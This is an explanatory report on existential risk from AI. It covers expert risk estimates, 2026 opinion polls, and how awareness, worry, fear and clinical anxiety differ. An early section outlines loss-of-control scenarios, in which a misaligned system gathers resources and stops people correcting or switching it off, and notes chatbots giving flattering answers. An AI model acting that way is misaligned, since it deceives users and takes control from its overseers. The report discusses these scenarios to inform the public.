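# How Much Ordinary People Should Engage with Existential Risk from AI, and How Awareness Differs from Anxiety

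## The question and where the public stood in late 2026

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which is roughly how the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2002. Under this definition, a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one, whereas a pandemic that killed a billion people probably would not be, because the survivors could rebuild. Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, most likely ones more capable than those of 2026, cause an existential catastrophe.

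For years, existential risk from AI was discussed mainly by a small group of philosophers and computer scientists. By the autumn of 2026, it had also become a concern for people who do not work on AI. Most Americans told pollsters that they were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. Few had done anything about it, and some were distressed enough to raise it with a therapist. How much time, attention, money or political effort ordinary people should give the risk depends partly on what it is and how large informed people think it is.

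### How AI could cause such a catastrophe

Most of the discussion concerns either loss of control or misuse. Concern about loss of control starts with how companies build AI. Engineers train a modern system rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well on examples and tests. Engineers can observe the outputs but understand only part of what happens inside, and a good score does not prove that the system has the aims they intended.

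In a chatbot, a mismatch of this kind produces a flattering or false answer. The worry is about future systems that carry out long plans on their own and outdo any human at science, strategy and persuasion. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources and hard to reach if the system is switched off. A system with a somewhat wrong goal would therefore have a reason to gather resources and stop people from correcting it, even without hating people. Researchers call the effort to give systems the aims their makers intend "alignment", and AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work "superintelligence". The fear is that companies will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. In a slower version, no system rebels, but governments and firms hand over more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until people could not take control back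 if they tried.

In cases of misuse, the AI does what a person asks, so harm can occur even if the system's aims are not faulty. A terrorist group might use it to design a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than any natural one. A ruler might use it to run the army and police without relying on the loyalty of soldiers and officers, and so hold power permanently. Misuse and misalignment therefore need different remedies. Perfect alignment would not stop a dictator with an obedient AI, and keeping AI away from terrorists would not help if the system's own aims were the problem. Critics doubt steps in both arguments. Some question whether training produces anything like lasting goals. Others accept that it might, but doubt that intelligence leads so easily to physical power.

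### How far apart the estimates are

Nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened, so every figure for this risk is a judgment. Even people who know the technology well can disagree widely. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the chance of catastrophe below 0.01 percent, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put it above 99 percent.

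Surveys give less extreme figures but still show plenty of disagreement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents answered a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. The narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one that includes it, so the wording must have affected the answers, even among specialists.

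In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a months-long tournament for subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. The two groups read each other's arguments but barely changed their estimates. The tournament predates the AI systems of 2026, and participants might answer differently now, but there is no reason to think the two groups would agree.

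A risk estimate also means little without its time span. In September 2026, a senior researcher at a leading AI company publicly put the risk at 10 percent within ten years, which is a much stronger claim than a 10 percent chance at some point in the future.

### The warnings of September 2026

The fullest account of that month's events is a blog essay, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had worked there and at its rival OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the next day, "We really do earnestly believe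 AI could kill all humans." His own estimate was a chance of more than 10 percent in the next ten years. Anthropic was doing what it could, he wrote, but still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Hubinger was describing systems that do not exist yet, and he judged current models to be low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety (September 2026) noted in "AISN #81". His estimate is still far above what most forecasters had given. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to at least 1 percent a year. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent, spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, comes to about 0.005 percent a year, roughly two hundred times less. An average American's chance of dying on the road is a little over 0.01 percent a year, so AI is a smaller danger to that person's life than traffic by the superforecasters' figure, but dozens of times larger by Hubinger's.

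Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay on 12 September that called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it, as Landymore reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "the direction is correct", according to SmarterArticles. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

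President Trump took the opposite view. When a reporter asked him on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any," and said his concern was that the United States might fail to win at AI. Two days later he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that would not happen, and he soon called the fear of extinction a hoax. In their Associated Press story on a poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) attribute his resistance to a slowdown to his concern that China would gain an advantage. Some academics were unmoved for other reasons. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called Terminator scenarios a distraction from real issues.

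Someone following the news that month therefore heard the builders of AI say that it might kill everyone and the president say that it would not, with no measurement to support either claim.

### What pollsters asked

Public First, a London polling company, asked 2,064 US adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, within a week of the resignation, to rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate. In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, and news stories rounded this up to "about two-thirds". Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore. Harris voters were somewhat more worried than Trump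 voters, though a majority of each saw at least a moderate risk. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction sincerely believe it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

Taken literally, the 17 percent figure means that one in six American adults holds a view close to Yampolskiy's, which very few AI researchers share. Some respondents surely mean it, but others may have chosen the top of the scale to express alarm or distrust of AI companies. A poll with a single question on the subject cannot distinguish the two groups.

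Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, used softer wording, measuring how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, which together make up the 73 percent reported in headlines; 14 percent were not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. Quinnipiac also asked which danger troubled people more. Fifty-two percent chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity", and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Public concern thus leans towards misuse, while Coxon and Hubinger were warning mainly about loss of control, so the 73 percent figure does not show that the public endorses their account of the danger.

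CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports similar findings. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were hopeful about scientific advances and uneasy about jobs, and they wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

That last result seems to clash with the *Politico* poll, in which 48 percent said that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31 percent wanted it to continue. The difference is probably due to the answers each poll offered. *Politico*'s respondents chose between pausing and continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 percent chose slowing down while 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Apparently, many people who choose a pause over continuing would accept a slowdown instead.

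It is also unclear whether the September warnings changed many minds. SmarterArticles asserts that belief in the danger "rose on cue", but no pollster seems to have asked comparable samples the same question just before and just after the warnings. Belief in the danger was already high long before then. In August 2023, YouGov found that 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to *Poll* (2023), a summary by the radio station WIOD. In October 2025, in a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. A slower rise in concern is easier to document. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by the middle of 2026.

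Academic research offers little help here. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found almost no empirical work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. Researchers had mostly asked about AI in general or about particular uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Evidence of public opinion on extinction comes largely from news polls with a few questions each, and the best-known polls cover only the United States.

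### Concerned, likely, and a top priority

Three kinds of question about existential risk need to be kept separate, but headlines treat these polls as measuring one thing, fear of AI. Biały and colleagues similarly criticize scholars for using "perception", "attitude", "opinion" and "trust" interchangeably, although the words mean different things.

People can say they are concerned about a possibility however unlikely they think it is. A parent can reasonably be very concerned about a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a child. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" makes concern even easier to report, since respondents need only think the outcome is possible and dislike the idea. A superforecaster who put the probability at 0.38 percent could have answered "very concerned", though LeCun could not easily have done so.

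Calling an outcome likely is a claim about its probability, and fewer people will make that claim than will express concern. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 percent of the 3,008 registered voters the magazine surveyed between 29 May and 3 June said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That is about half of YouGov's 53 percent from the previous October, and opinion could hardly have fallen so far in eight months of mounting warnings. The Argument sampled registered voters and YouGov sampled all adults, but a good part of the gap probably comes from the wording, because "destroy humanity", unlike "go extinct", can suggest the ruin of a way of life. *Politico*'s "moderate risk" falls somewhere between concern and likelihood, and one respondent may mean 5 percent by it while another means 40.

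When voters rank issues, AI competes with everyday concerns such as rent. In the same survey by The Argument, 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Since 27 percent thought extinction likely overall, only about 2 percent both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. Rounding makes that figure approximate, but most of the voters who named AI did so without expecting extinction, perhaps because of jobs.

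The hardest test of public concern about AI is whether people name it as a problem unprompted. Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,200 adults between 1 and 19 July and asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The government and poor leadership came first with 28 percent, followed by immigration with 12 percent, and the economy and the cost of living with 11 percent each. "Advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category to AI, drew less than half of one percent, and in the first seven months of 2026 it reached 1 percent only once, in April. Some worry about AI may be counted under other headings, such as unemployment. Few people name any distant danger in answer to this question. Even after decades of campaigning and news coverage, the environment, pollution and climate change together drew 1 percent.

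Gallup did this fieldwork before the September warnings, so it cannot show how they affected people's priorities. Later polls suggest that familiar worries stayed on top. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led the list in Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published on 29 October, and YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) put prices first in the same month. Such polls need careful reading, though, because people cannot choose an item the pollster has not listed. SmarterArticles emphasises that AI was absent from the sixteen worries Gallup measured in March 2026, but that absence reflects Gallup's expectations more than the public's.

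When pollsters do offer AI as an option, it can rank high. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which Marketplace covered in *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), found people more afraid of AI's effects on politics or the economy than of climate change, cyberterrorism or running short of money. These fears are about jobs and elections, not extinction. Ortutay and Sanders report a similar mixture of concerns in the AP-NORC poll of early October. Sixty-four percent said that AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents can rate every goal as important, which is why such questions produce large majorities for nearly everything.

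In these surveys, about three-quarters of Americans say they are concerned about AI's threat to human survival, a quarter to a half think catastrophe is likely, and almost nobody names AI as the country's biggest problem. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change fast. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022. His view is conjecture, but it is consistent with how little people had done about the risk. The largest AI safety protest up to February 2026 drew about three hundred people in London.

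A person can give all of these answers without contradicting herself. She may be very concerned that AI could end human life but think it improbable, and so vote based on grocery prices. She may also think it fairly likely and still vote that way because she sees nothing that she or her congressman could do about it. The second position is harder to defend, but pollsters can't distinguish it from the first.

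The first question is what an ordinary person should know, since she would have reason to live differently depending on whether LeCun's estimate or Hubinger's is right, and she has no obvious way to choose between them. She also has to live with whatever she concludes, so the second question is whether fear is a fitting response to a danger this large and uncertain, and whether it does her or anyone else any good. The third is what she should do. In 2026, three hundred people marched and a hundred million adults were concerned, and it is not obvious which group had misjudged its situation.

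## Awareness, worry, fear and anxiety told apart

Someone who told Quinnipiac in September that she was very concerned about AI may have lain awake over it for weeks, or may have first thought about it when the interviewer asked. The word "concerned" covers several states, which differ in what they are about, how they feel, where they direct attention and what ends them.

| State | What it is about | How it feels | Effect on attention | What ends it |
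|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | A risk the person finds credible, its rough size, and what experts dispute | Like nothing in particular | Slight, until a choice or a news story makes the risk relevant | Forgetting, or evidence that the risk isn't credible |
| Worry | What might go wrong, and sometimes what to do about it | Uneasy | Keeps returning to the same questions | An answer or a decision, if one is available; otherwise distraction or sleep |
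| Fear | A danger the person takes to be real and definite | Alarm, with an urge to escape or fight | Locks onto the danger | Getting away, or the danger passing |
| Anxiety | A threat that may or may not come to anything | Tense and apprehensive | Searches for signs of trouble and for information | The uncertainty clearing up, or the person coming to terms with it |
| Anxious mood | Nothing specific, or the future in general | A diffuse heaviness or unease | Makes unrelated things look threatening | Rest, time, a change of circumstances |

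This report follows Kurth's *Moral Anxiety and Moral Agency* (2015) in distinguishing fear from anxiety by the property a person attributes to the emotion's object. Someone who fears a dog sees it as dangerous, while someone who is anxious sees a situation as holding a threat that they cannot predict or control, or that may not exist. On this account, most of what newspapers call fear of AI is anxiety, because estimates of the risk vary so widely and most people have no settled view of which to trust. Poll respondents who sincerely called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" are closer to fear.

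Moods are harder to tell apart from these states because people tend to give them an object afterwards. Kurth (2018), in *The Anxious Mind*, holds that an emotion responds to something particular and prompts behaviour suited to it, while a mood reflects a person's reserves of energy and affects how she responds to whatever she meets next. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, uses "existential mood" more widely, for a mood of the times that arises from what people assume about whether extinction is possible, how probable it is and how soon it might come. The essay's title comes from a political scientist's reply to an ordinary "how are you" in about 2017. An exhausted person who reads about AI may well name it as the cause of her mood. If she is wrong, a reassuring argument about AI will not help her much.

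Worry is thinking, so it can succeed or fail at settling a question. Suppose a father spends three evenings wondering whether the September warnings should change anything he does. He reads a little, decides to write to his senator and leave his savings alone, and stops. Another parent asks herself every night whether her daughter will live to be thirty. Nothing she could read tonight would answer that question, and she has not connected any possible answer to something she might do. Both parents worry, but only the father's worry was directed at a decision that could end it. Kurth suggests that reflection increases anxiety instead of relieving it when people monitor themselves to a clinical degree, or when they relive a situation from the inside instead of viewing it as an observer would.

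### When anxiety is a disorder

Generalised anxiety disorder is the diagnosis that comes nearest to constant worry about the future. The criteria come from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Generalized Anxiety Disorder Comparison* (2016), a document from the US government's mental health agency, lists them. In paraphrase, a clinician must find all of the following:

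- The person has felt excessive anxiety and worry on most days for six months or longer, and about several things, such as work or school.
- She finds the worry hard to control.
- She has at least three of six symptoms: restlessness, tiring easily, trouble concentrating, irritability, muscle tension and disturbed sleep.
- The condition causes her significant distress, or gets in the way of her work, her social life or something else important.
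- No drug, medical illness or other mental disorder explains it better.

For children, one of the six symptoms is enough, according to BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors that gives the wording of the manual's later revision.

The list includes no beliefs about the world, so someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate but sleeps and works as usual meets none of the criteria. Someone who is anxious only about AI may not meet the requirement of several topics, although worry about AI spreads easily to jobs, savings and children. Because of the time requirement, someone whose trouble began with the warnings of September 2026 could not receive the diagnosis before March 2027, however severe their symptoms were.

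The word "excessive" in the diagnostic criteria suggests that people whose worry is in proportion to a real danger do not qualify for the diagnosis. Ruscio, Rassaby and colleagues (2024) examined the effects of this requirement in *The case for eliminating excessive worry as a requirement for generalized anxiety*, using interviews with 133,614 adults in 25 countries. They compared 3,595 people who had met every criterion at some point in their lives with 2,096 who had met every criterion except excessiveness, because they did not regard their worry as unreasonable or too strong. Among those ill in the past year, the people with "excessive" worry had been entirely unable to work or carry on normally for an average of 33 days, compared with 30 days for the others. Dropping the requirement would raise the share of people who have the disorder at some point in life from 2.6 to 4.0 percent.

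The evidence is limited because respondents judged for themselves whether their worry was excessive, and chronic worriers may be poor judges of that. Money and family were common topics, and about 18 percent of each group worried about social problems such as war or the environment, but AI was not on the interviewers' list. Some psychiatrists also object to calling a severe but proportionate reaction to hardship an illness. Still, the interviews give good reason to ask separately whether a worry is justified and whether the person needs help. Anxious people and their friends often treat these as one question, but showing that a worry is justified does not settle whether the person needs help.

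### Fitting, useful and good

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson drew a similar distinction for emotions in general in "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000). An emotion is fitting if it represents its object correctly, so the question is "whether [a] feeling gets it right". Fear of monsters under the bed is unfitting because there are no monsters. An emotion can be fitting without being useful. In *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, Ferguson (2025) gives the example of a scuba diver who panics. Her danger may be real and her panic fitting, but panic makes it harder to reach the surface safely.

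Moral goodness is also distinct. A review of D'Arms and Jacobson's 2023 book *Rational Sentimentalism* illustrates this with a racist joke, which may be funny even though it is wrong to be amused by it. The moralistic fallacy is to conclude that the joke isn't funny because being amused by it would be wrong.

Whether fear is useful is not evidence of how dangerous AI is, but people confuse the two. Some tell a frightened friend that fear will not help, and then treat the danger as smaller. Campaigners can make the opposite mistake if they think fear must be warranted because it gets people to marches. Whether it does is a question for psychologists, which a later section takes up.

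When fittingness and usefulness conflict, it isn't obvious which should take priority. Some people concede that someone's anger is apt but want him to drop it because it is counterproductive. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, whom Ferguson discusses, thinks they should give an argument for putting prudence first. An anxious person might demand the same of someone who tells her to calm down, but she may have less reason to. Anger at an injustice can be a way of standing by its victims, whereas it is hard to see how losing sleep over AI helps anyone.

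### The case for some anxiety

Kurth argues that anxiety can help people think and act well, whereas philosophers from the Stoics onward have treated it as an obstacle. His favourite examples are people facing a decision. The surgeon Henry Marsh, after more than four hundred brain operations, still becomes anxious as he cuts closer to healthy tissue, and he uses the feeling to judge when to stop. In another example, a daughter whose mother has advanced Alzheimer's is inclined to accept a doctor's advice and choose a nursing home. Her unease makes her remember a promise never to do so, and she begins to ask whether her mother would have released her from it in this situation.

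Kurth uses the daughter's case to argue that people should cultivate anxiety about whether their decisions are correct. By this he means learning to feel it at the right times and in the right way, not feeling more of it. In his view, good moral decisions come from people who respond to reasons, which requires the ability to notice when their own beliefs and values conflict, work out what is wrong, and revise them. Anxiety about a decision prompts people to use these abilities because it interrupts what they were about to do and pushes them to reflect and gather information. He cites an experiment by the political scientist Michael MacKuen and colleagues (2010), in which people who became anxious when someone challenged their position on affirmative action looked for more information, including evidence against their position.

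One objection is that humility and curiosity would have the same benefits as anxiety without the discomfort. Kurth replies that those traits help once a person has seen that there is a problem, while anxiety makes her stop and notice it. A second objection is that anxious people reason badly because they look for excuses. He thinks this is true of anxiety about punishment or social standing, because the person wants to protect herself, but less true of anxiety about doing the right thing, because she wants to be accurate. Kurth also reports that psychologists have found that anxiety mostly harms performance when people know someone is evaluating them. He answers that anxiety is usually mild unease and only occasionally intense.

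Kurth's historical example supports his view less well than he acknowledges. John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker, felt uneasy when his employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He told both his employer and the buyer that slave-keeping was inconsistent with Christianity, and he later became a prominent abolitionist. Anxiety made him think and speak, but he still wrote the bill that day.

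Whether anxiety about AI is useful depends largely on the question behind it. "Am I doing enough, and is it the right thing?" resembles the daughter's question. Someone anxious about it can gather information, ask a friend and reach a decision, and Kurth's argument gives her some reason to welcome the unease that makes her do so. But if her question is "Will AI kill my children?", even the best-informed people disagree about the answer, and no amount of searching will settle it. If Kurth is right about what anxiety is for, much of the anxiety that people feel about extinction prompts them to look for information that does not exist.

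### Does a 1 percent chance of extinction call for overwhelming fear?

A simple argument leads to the conclusion that calm about AI is a mistake even for people who think catastrophe improbable:

1. Fear is fitting only if its strength matches the size of the danger.
2. The size of a danger is its probability multiplied by how bad the outcome would be.
3. Human extinction would be immeasurably bad.
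4. The chance that AI causes it is at least 1 percent.
5. So overwhelming fear is the fitting response, and anyone who feels less has misjudged the danger.

Most philosophers of emotion accept some version of the claim that fear should match danger. Someone who fears a wasp more than a gas leak is making a mistake. But this example shows only that greater dangers merit greater fear. The argument works only if fear should keep growing with the danger, without limit. People can only feel so much fear. A parent who sees her child step in front of a car is probably close to the maximum, so she couldn't feel a fear billions of times stronger. And if people reserved their strongest fear for extinction, the child in the road would merit a fear too faint to notice, which can't be right.

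In *Affective Engagement*, a doctoral thesis from Lund University, Pál-Wallin rejects the matching claim for a different reason. On this view, emotions express what a person cares about and is committed to, so whether an emotion fits depends on all of that person's values. No single strength of fear would then fit everyone who faces the same risk. It is plausible that different levels of fear would fit a parent and a hermit, but the view makes it hard to explain what a man gets wrong if he cares about nobody's future and feels nothing.

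Multiplying an outcome's probability by its badness is a standard rule for choosing between actions, but it may be a poor rule for feelings. In the undated blog essay *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, the writer thinks an evil superintelligent computer is unlikely, agrees that stakes this high justify efforts to prevent one, and is glad that safety researchers are making them. None of this implies that anyone should panic. A city can spend heavily on flood defences because a flood would be terrible, and its residents can still reasonably sleep soundly.

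The word "immeasurably" also causes a problem for the multiplication. If it means infinitely bad, any probability above zero gives an infinite danger. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 percent would then call for the same terror as Yampolskiy's 99 percent, as would the chance of a large asteroid, and the 1 percent in the argument would make no difference. If "immeasurably" means only very bad and hard to quantify, the conclusion no longer follows automatically, and someone has to say how bad. Philosophers disagree about that. Some count mainly the eight billion people who would die, and others add all the generations who would never live, which makes the loss vastly greater. Premise 4 is also just one side of the dispute over the estimates.

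Even if the premises hold, a calm person isn't necessarily making a mistake, because a fitting emotion is closer to being permitted than required. Nobody errs by failing to laugh at every funny joke. According to the review of *Rational Sentimentalism*, D'Arms and Jacobson similarly hold that virtuous people won't fear everything that is fearsome. It would be a mistake to judge that there is nothing to fear, but a person can be calm without judging that.

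Philosophers who study grief have asked whether it can be fitting for an emotion to fade while the reason for it remains. In "Do Reasons Expire?" (2018), Berislav Marušić describes how his grief for his mother diminished within weeks, although she was still dead and mattered to him as much as before. This puzzled him, because his reason to grieve remained and yet it seemed wrong to grieve forever. Oded Na'aman has answered that an emotion is a process with stages, so what fits at the start need not fit later, even if the facts stay the same. Fear is a harder case than grief because a future danger may still require a response, and someone who stops fearing it may stop watching for it. But if she has taken in the risk, decided what to do and will notice important news, it's hard to say what continued fear at full strength would add. If her fear fades because she has forgotten the evidence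 or stopped believing it, she has lost her awareness too.

### Ten percent in ten years, compared with ordinary mortality

It helps to compare the estimates with the ordinary risk of dying. Recent US life tables, which show how many people of each age die before their next birthday, imply that a 40-year-old has a 2 to 3 percent chance of dying before 50, with men above the average and women below it. A 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the decade would be three to five times as large as that person's risk from all ordinary causes combined. If the superforecasters' figure is spread evenly over the century, AI would add about 0.05 percentage points in ten years, roughly a fiftieth of the ordinary risk.

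The average American's chance of dying within ten years reaches 10 percent in the late fifties. People of that age make wills, have their blood pressure checked and book holidays. Few of them are terrified, and few of their friends think they should be. Their calm suggests that a risk of this size doesn't call for terror, unless they are all in denial. In that case, almost everyone over sixty is making a serious emotional mistake almost all the time, which is possible, but few people will accept it.

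So if a 10 percent risk from AI merits much more fear than turning 58, the reason must be what would happen to other people, not the size of the threat to one's own life. Everyone else would die too, including one's children, who would otherwise have had a far smaller chance of dying in those years, and there would be no future generations. These are good reasons to think extinction is worse than one's own death, but they are also the parts of extinction that people find hardest to feel.

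### The case for cultivating fear

Some philosophers have responded to that last difficulty by arguing that people should work at being afraid. Günther Anders, a German philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons from the 1950s, thought that people had become able to make things whose effects they could not imagine. Anyone can mourn one dead person, but most people feel little about a weapon that could kill millions because they cannot imagine so many deaths. He concluded that people in the nuclear age were not afraid enough and had to train their imaginations until their fear matched the danger. He wanted them to fear for future generations, and he wanted that fear to drive them into the streets to protest rather than into shelters.

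Hans Jonas developed the idea into a theory in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), a book that influenced the German Greens. As Ferguson reconstructs the theory, technology lets human actions affect the distant future, but people's feelings still respond mainly to what is near. People do not act on a duty they do not feel, so they have a further duty to bring distant harm closer by "an effort of reason and imagination" until it frightens them. Jonas called this a heuristic of fear, partly because he thought we discover what we value by picturing its loss. He was thinking more of pollution and exhausted resources than of the bomb. Greta Thunberg made a similar demand at Davos in 2019 when she said, "I want you to panic."

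Ferguson defends Jonas against the obvious objection that nobody can have a duty to feel something, since people can't feel things on command. Ferguson replies that people have some control over what they imagine. For example, a driver approaching the junction where she once nearly crashed can recall the near miss and drive more carefully. The duty would be to imagine danger in this way, whether or not real fear follows.

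Other objections are harder to meet. People can act for future generations because they accept an argument, and Jonas offered little evidence that they must be frightened first. He did not say who should be afraid or how much, so his duty to fear seems to fall as heavily on a ten-year-old as on a government minister. Fear can also turn into despair or denial. Jonas called fear only the "first word" in the search for what is good, but he gave almost no guidance on how to move on from it. He was also willing to accept a temporary loss of freedom for the sake of survival and saw merits in a well-informed tyranny, which suggests how much people may concede once they have made fear a duty.

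The argument is also weaker when applied to an AI catastrophe that people expect soon. Jonas thought that fear arises on its own when a danger is close enough to hit us, and he wanted to cultivate it for harms to strangers in the far future. A catastrophe within ten years, as Hubinger fears, would hit nearly everyone now alive, so the people who most firmly expect it have the least need to cultivate fear. Jonas's argument is more relevant to voters who think extinction likely and still rank other issues above AI. Even for them, picturing the outcome seriously once might satisfy him, since he never asked anyone to picture it every night.

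### Four people

A bus driver spent a few evenings reading about AI. She thinks the chance of extinction in her children's lifetime is a few percent, knows that some respected people put it far higher and others far lower, and has written to her congressman. The reading frightened her for about a week. She is now calm and informed, and she has no disorder. Her calm is a mistake only if she has quietly stopped believing what she read, though Anders would ask whether she ever really imagined extinction.

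Her brother is just as calm. He has heard that some people in AI are worried, but he assumes they have watched too many films and could not say what they think might happen. If LeCun is right, his lack of fear fits the danger, but only by luck, because he has done nothing to find out. He lacks awareness, and he could acquire it without becoming anxious.

A teacher has been anxious since the spring and runs a local group that lobbies for AI regulation. Her unease makes her check her facts again before each meeting with a legislator, and twice she has caught a mistake. Kurth would approve of anxiety that has this effect. But she has also slept badly on most nights for seven months, snaps at her pupils and can't stop worrying about the group, her job and her parents' health. Her lobbying doesn't rule out generalised anxiety disorder, and she has good reason to see a doctor about it.

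The last is a student who accepts the 10 percent estimate. For five weeks he has been reading forecasts until three in the morning, and he has stopped applying for jobs because he sees no point. His anxiety may be proportionate to the danger as he understands it, and it hasn't lasted long enough for the diagnosis. But it has led to no decision except, by default, not applying for jobs. His friends keep telling him that the risk is exaggerated, but he out-argues them each time.

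## What sustained worry does to people

Nobody knows how many people are in that student's position. Journalists have interviewed therapists and parents, and researchers have sorted through forum posts, but no one appears to have followed a representative group of people who worry about AI catastrophe to see how they fare. Most research on "AI anxiety" is about jobs and classrooms. The best substitutes are studies of worry about climate change and nuclear war. People who worry a lot about these threats tend to be unhappier than people who don't, but it is hard to tell how much of the unhappiness comes from the worry.

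### What therapists and parents reported in autumn 2026

By the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his post on X had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Some people will have seen it several times, but probably few warnings of extinction have ever spread so fast.

Within a month, *The New York Times* reported on 1 October that Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, regularly discussed clients' fears about AI with them. Coleman (2026) summarised the story for *The Week* in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. Thompson said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and that it also troubled clients outside the technology industry. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, proposed the term "techistential dread" for the dizziness of not knowing whether a new advance will help people or harm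 them. The term covers lost opportunities as well as threats to humanity. Coleman expects the number of such clients to grow exponentially, but gives no count.

Reports like these are weak evidence that the September warnings made people ill. About 3 percent of American adults, some seven million people, have generalised anxiety disorder in any given year, and their worries often follow the news. Many of them would have raised AI with their therapists that month even if the warnings had made nobody newly ill. Therapists in Silicon Valley also see an unusual mix of clients, since many people there build AI or fear that it will replace them.

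Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. Thriveworks sells therapy, so it has an interest in the result. The figure also covers anxiety about AI in general, not just existential risk, so it could include someone worried about her pension or her son's homework.

Parents described something closer to fear of extinction. *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report (Shammas, 2026), describes Molly Kinder, a mother of three in Washington who runs an organisation concerned with AI's effects on jobs. She had just hugged her four-year-old at school and was walking home, scrolling through the warnings, when she stopped dead. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said. Her professional knowledge evidently did not protect her from the shock. Such a shock may fade within days or turn into months of worry, and an interview in the same month is too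 early to show which happened.

A parent of two toddlers describes worry that built up more slowly in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is anyone else also getting more worried about hard takeoff*. (A hard takeoff is a sudden leap in AI's abilities that leaves people no time to react.) The writer expects medicine to keep the children alive to at least 110, which leaves so much time that the writer thinks a dangerous superintelligence is nearly certain to arrive during their lives. The post also mentions mass unemployment, and it is hard to say how much of the fear comes from that rather than from superintelligence.

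### What studies of "AI anxiety" measure

Psychologists have several questionnaires for AI anxiety, but a person terrified of human extinction could score low on the best known one because its items measure other worries. In the version that *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) used with school students, eleven items covered anxiety about learning to use AI and about being replaced by it. The items on learning averaged 3.09 on a seven-point scale. The students agreed most strongly that AI might make people lazier (4.46), and next that it would make them dependent (4.03).

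In a 2024 survey by the American Psychological Association, 41 percent of US workers worried that AI would make some or all of their job duties obsolete. Researchers also study anxiety as an effect of using AI. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes et al., 2025) lists it among the risks, alongside weaker critical thinking and the loss of skills.

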